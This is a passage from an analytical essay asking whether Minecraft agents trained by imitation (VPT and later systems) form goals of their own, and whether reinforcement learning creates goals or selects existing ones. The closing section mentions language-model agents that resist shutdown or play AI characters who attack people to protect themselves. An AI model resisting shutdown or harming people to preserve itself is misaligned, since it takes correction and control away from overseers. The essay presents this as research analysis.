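A player who gathers wood usually wants it for something, and a model that imitates the player well enough might pursue the same goal just as steadily. Shanahan and colleagues would attribute that goal to the character the network is playing, not to the network itself. But they concede that this distinction "starts to look a little moot" when the role-play has real effects, for instance when the system can send email.

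A model trained to imitate people could inherit their interest in resources and safety, and such goals matter for predicting what it will do. But they are not evidence that training creates goals that were absent from the data.

Borrowed goals should also vary between runs, as they do between players. In the foundation model, they can't last long without help from the game world because VPT's memory is too short. Imitation doesn't cause that limit, so a version with a longer memory could keep a borrowed goal for longer.

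### Do rewards create a goal or select one?

Reinforcement learning readily trained a network like the foundation model towards one target, the diamond pickaxe. Developers also use reinforcement learning on commercial chatbots, as Shanahan and colleagues note. If "training by default" includes reinforcement learning, the foundation model's free play is evidence only about the training that comes before it.

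Hubinger and colleagues discuss the possibility that reinforcement learning partly selects behaviour a predictor already has. This applies when training penalises the network for moving away from its original probabilities, as OpenAI's training of VPT did. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the original probability of a whole run τ, $R(\tau)$ is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result, ignoring chance events in the game, is

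$$p(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

The foundation model makes a crafting table in 1.7% of runs. If training with a reward made those runs 1,000 times more likely relative to the others, they would make up about 95% of all runs. The model would then seem to have acquired a strong desire to make crafting tables, even though it could already have produced every one of those runs before the reward was applied.

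Selection is a less natural explanation for the diamond pickaxe. The foundation model never made even a wooden pickaxe in a thousand hours, so its chance of making a diamond one before reward training must have been extremely small. The reward-trained model also makes iron pickaxes more often than contractors who were trying for a diamond one, which is some evidence that it does more than imitate a player. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning generally preserves a predictor or turns it into something else.

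### Larger models trained on video

Later Minecraft agents learn from more video or use larger networks, but their developers usually supply the aim.

| System | Gameplay video | Source of the aim |
|---|---|---|
| VPT foundation model | About 70,000 hours | None supplied |
| Pan-4B | About 500,000 hours | A goal given to the model |
| Mirror in the diamond task | 2,946 hours for the planner's Minecraft pretraining | A text prompt for the current step |
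| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours | A task label and rewards |

Pan-4B is a 2026 model from Pantograph. Alex, one of the company's founders, wrote in an online discussion that it had learned to fight monsters, build walls and explore to find visual goals. It can attempt new tasks without further training, but its behaviour is not yet very consistent. Alex also called goal conditioning "just a training objective" and compared it to predicting the next piece of text. These comments describe only play towards a goal, so they include nothing comparable to VPT's free play.

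The same is true of Dreamer 4's diamond experiment. Hafner and colleagues gave their agent a task label and improved it with rewards inside a learned simulation of the game. Their useful evidence on free play is their test of VPT.

Mirror separates skill from aim more clearly. In the diamond task, hand-written rules choose the next instruction based on the character's inventory, health and open menus. The planner receives this instruction, but the network that presses the keys does not. When the agent can't yet mine a block, the planner keeps generating frames in which the block breaks, and the agent keeps trying until random variation in its actions works. This persistence, which a viewer might see as determination, comes from an instruction and repeated prediction.

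After about 140 hours of practice without rewards or recorded expert actions, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes. Its planner has 14 billion parameters, 28 times as many as the largest VPT foundation model, but Ryu and colleagues report that it still needed something else to supply the steps for the hour-long diamond task.

Another of their experiments makes scale look more important. The agent had to escape from a lava lake, and returned to its starting point whenever it fell in. When the researchers cleared its history after each death, it escaped 3% of the time. When it kept its history, it escaped more often and its attempts favoured a particular direction. A cloned VPT policy got no comparable benefit from keeping its memory. Players change course after dying, so a predictor with a longer memory should learn to copy this behaviour, which is also a sign of pursuing a goal.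 Larger imitators may therefore look more goal-directed even if all their goals are copied from players.

In the main Mirror experiments, the agent had either a task or an expert to follow. But Ryu and colleagues also use a planner without a task, to make the instructed planner follow its instruction more strictly. Running the agent with only the planner that has no task would come close to VPT's free play.

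The model in *NitroGen* allows a different kind of test because it learned from 40,000 hours of video across more than 1,000 games. It had less than 40 hours per game on average, so its skill in any one game may be limited. But if it favoured the same outcome in many games whose players wanted different things, habits specific to each game would be a less convincing explanation.

### Language-model agents without a task

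A language-model agent left without a task is only loosely comparable to VPT in free play. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot usually starts with a hidden prompt that introduces its character and gives sample dialogue. Telling the agent to do whatever it likes is another instruction, and the model can respond by playing a character who has been given freedom. VPT's foundation model sees only the game and is given no description of itself.

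The training data differ too. Language models are trained on many stories about AI systems, including systems that attack people to protect themselves, and Shanahan and colleagues expect a suitably prompted chatbot to play that part. A language-model agent that resists being shut down might be following such a story or pursuing a goal it learned through reinforcement learning. The VPT foundation model was trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, without reinforcement learning, so the source of its behavior is easier to identify.

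Language-model agents can also commit themselves to a choice by writing it down. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model playing twenty questions could write the object it has picked in a hidden monologue and consult it later. An agent that keeps notes could do the same with a goal it had chosen almost at random, and still be pursuing it hours later. VPT can't write notes to itself, and a wood log in its item bar doesn't show what the wood was for.
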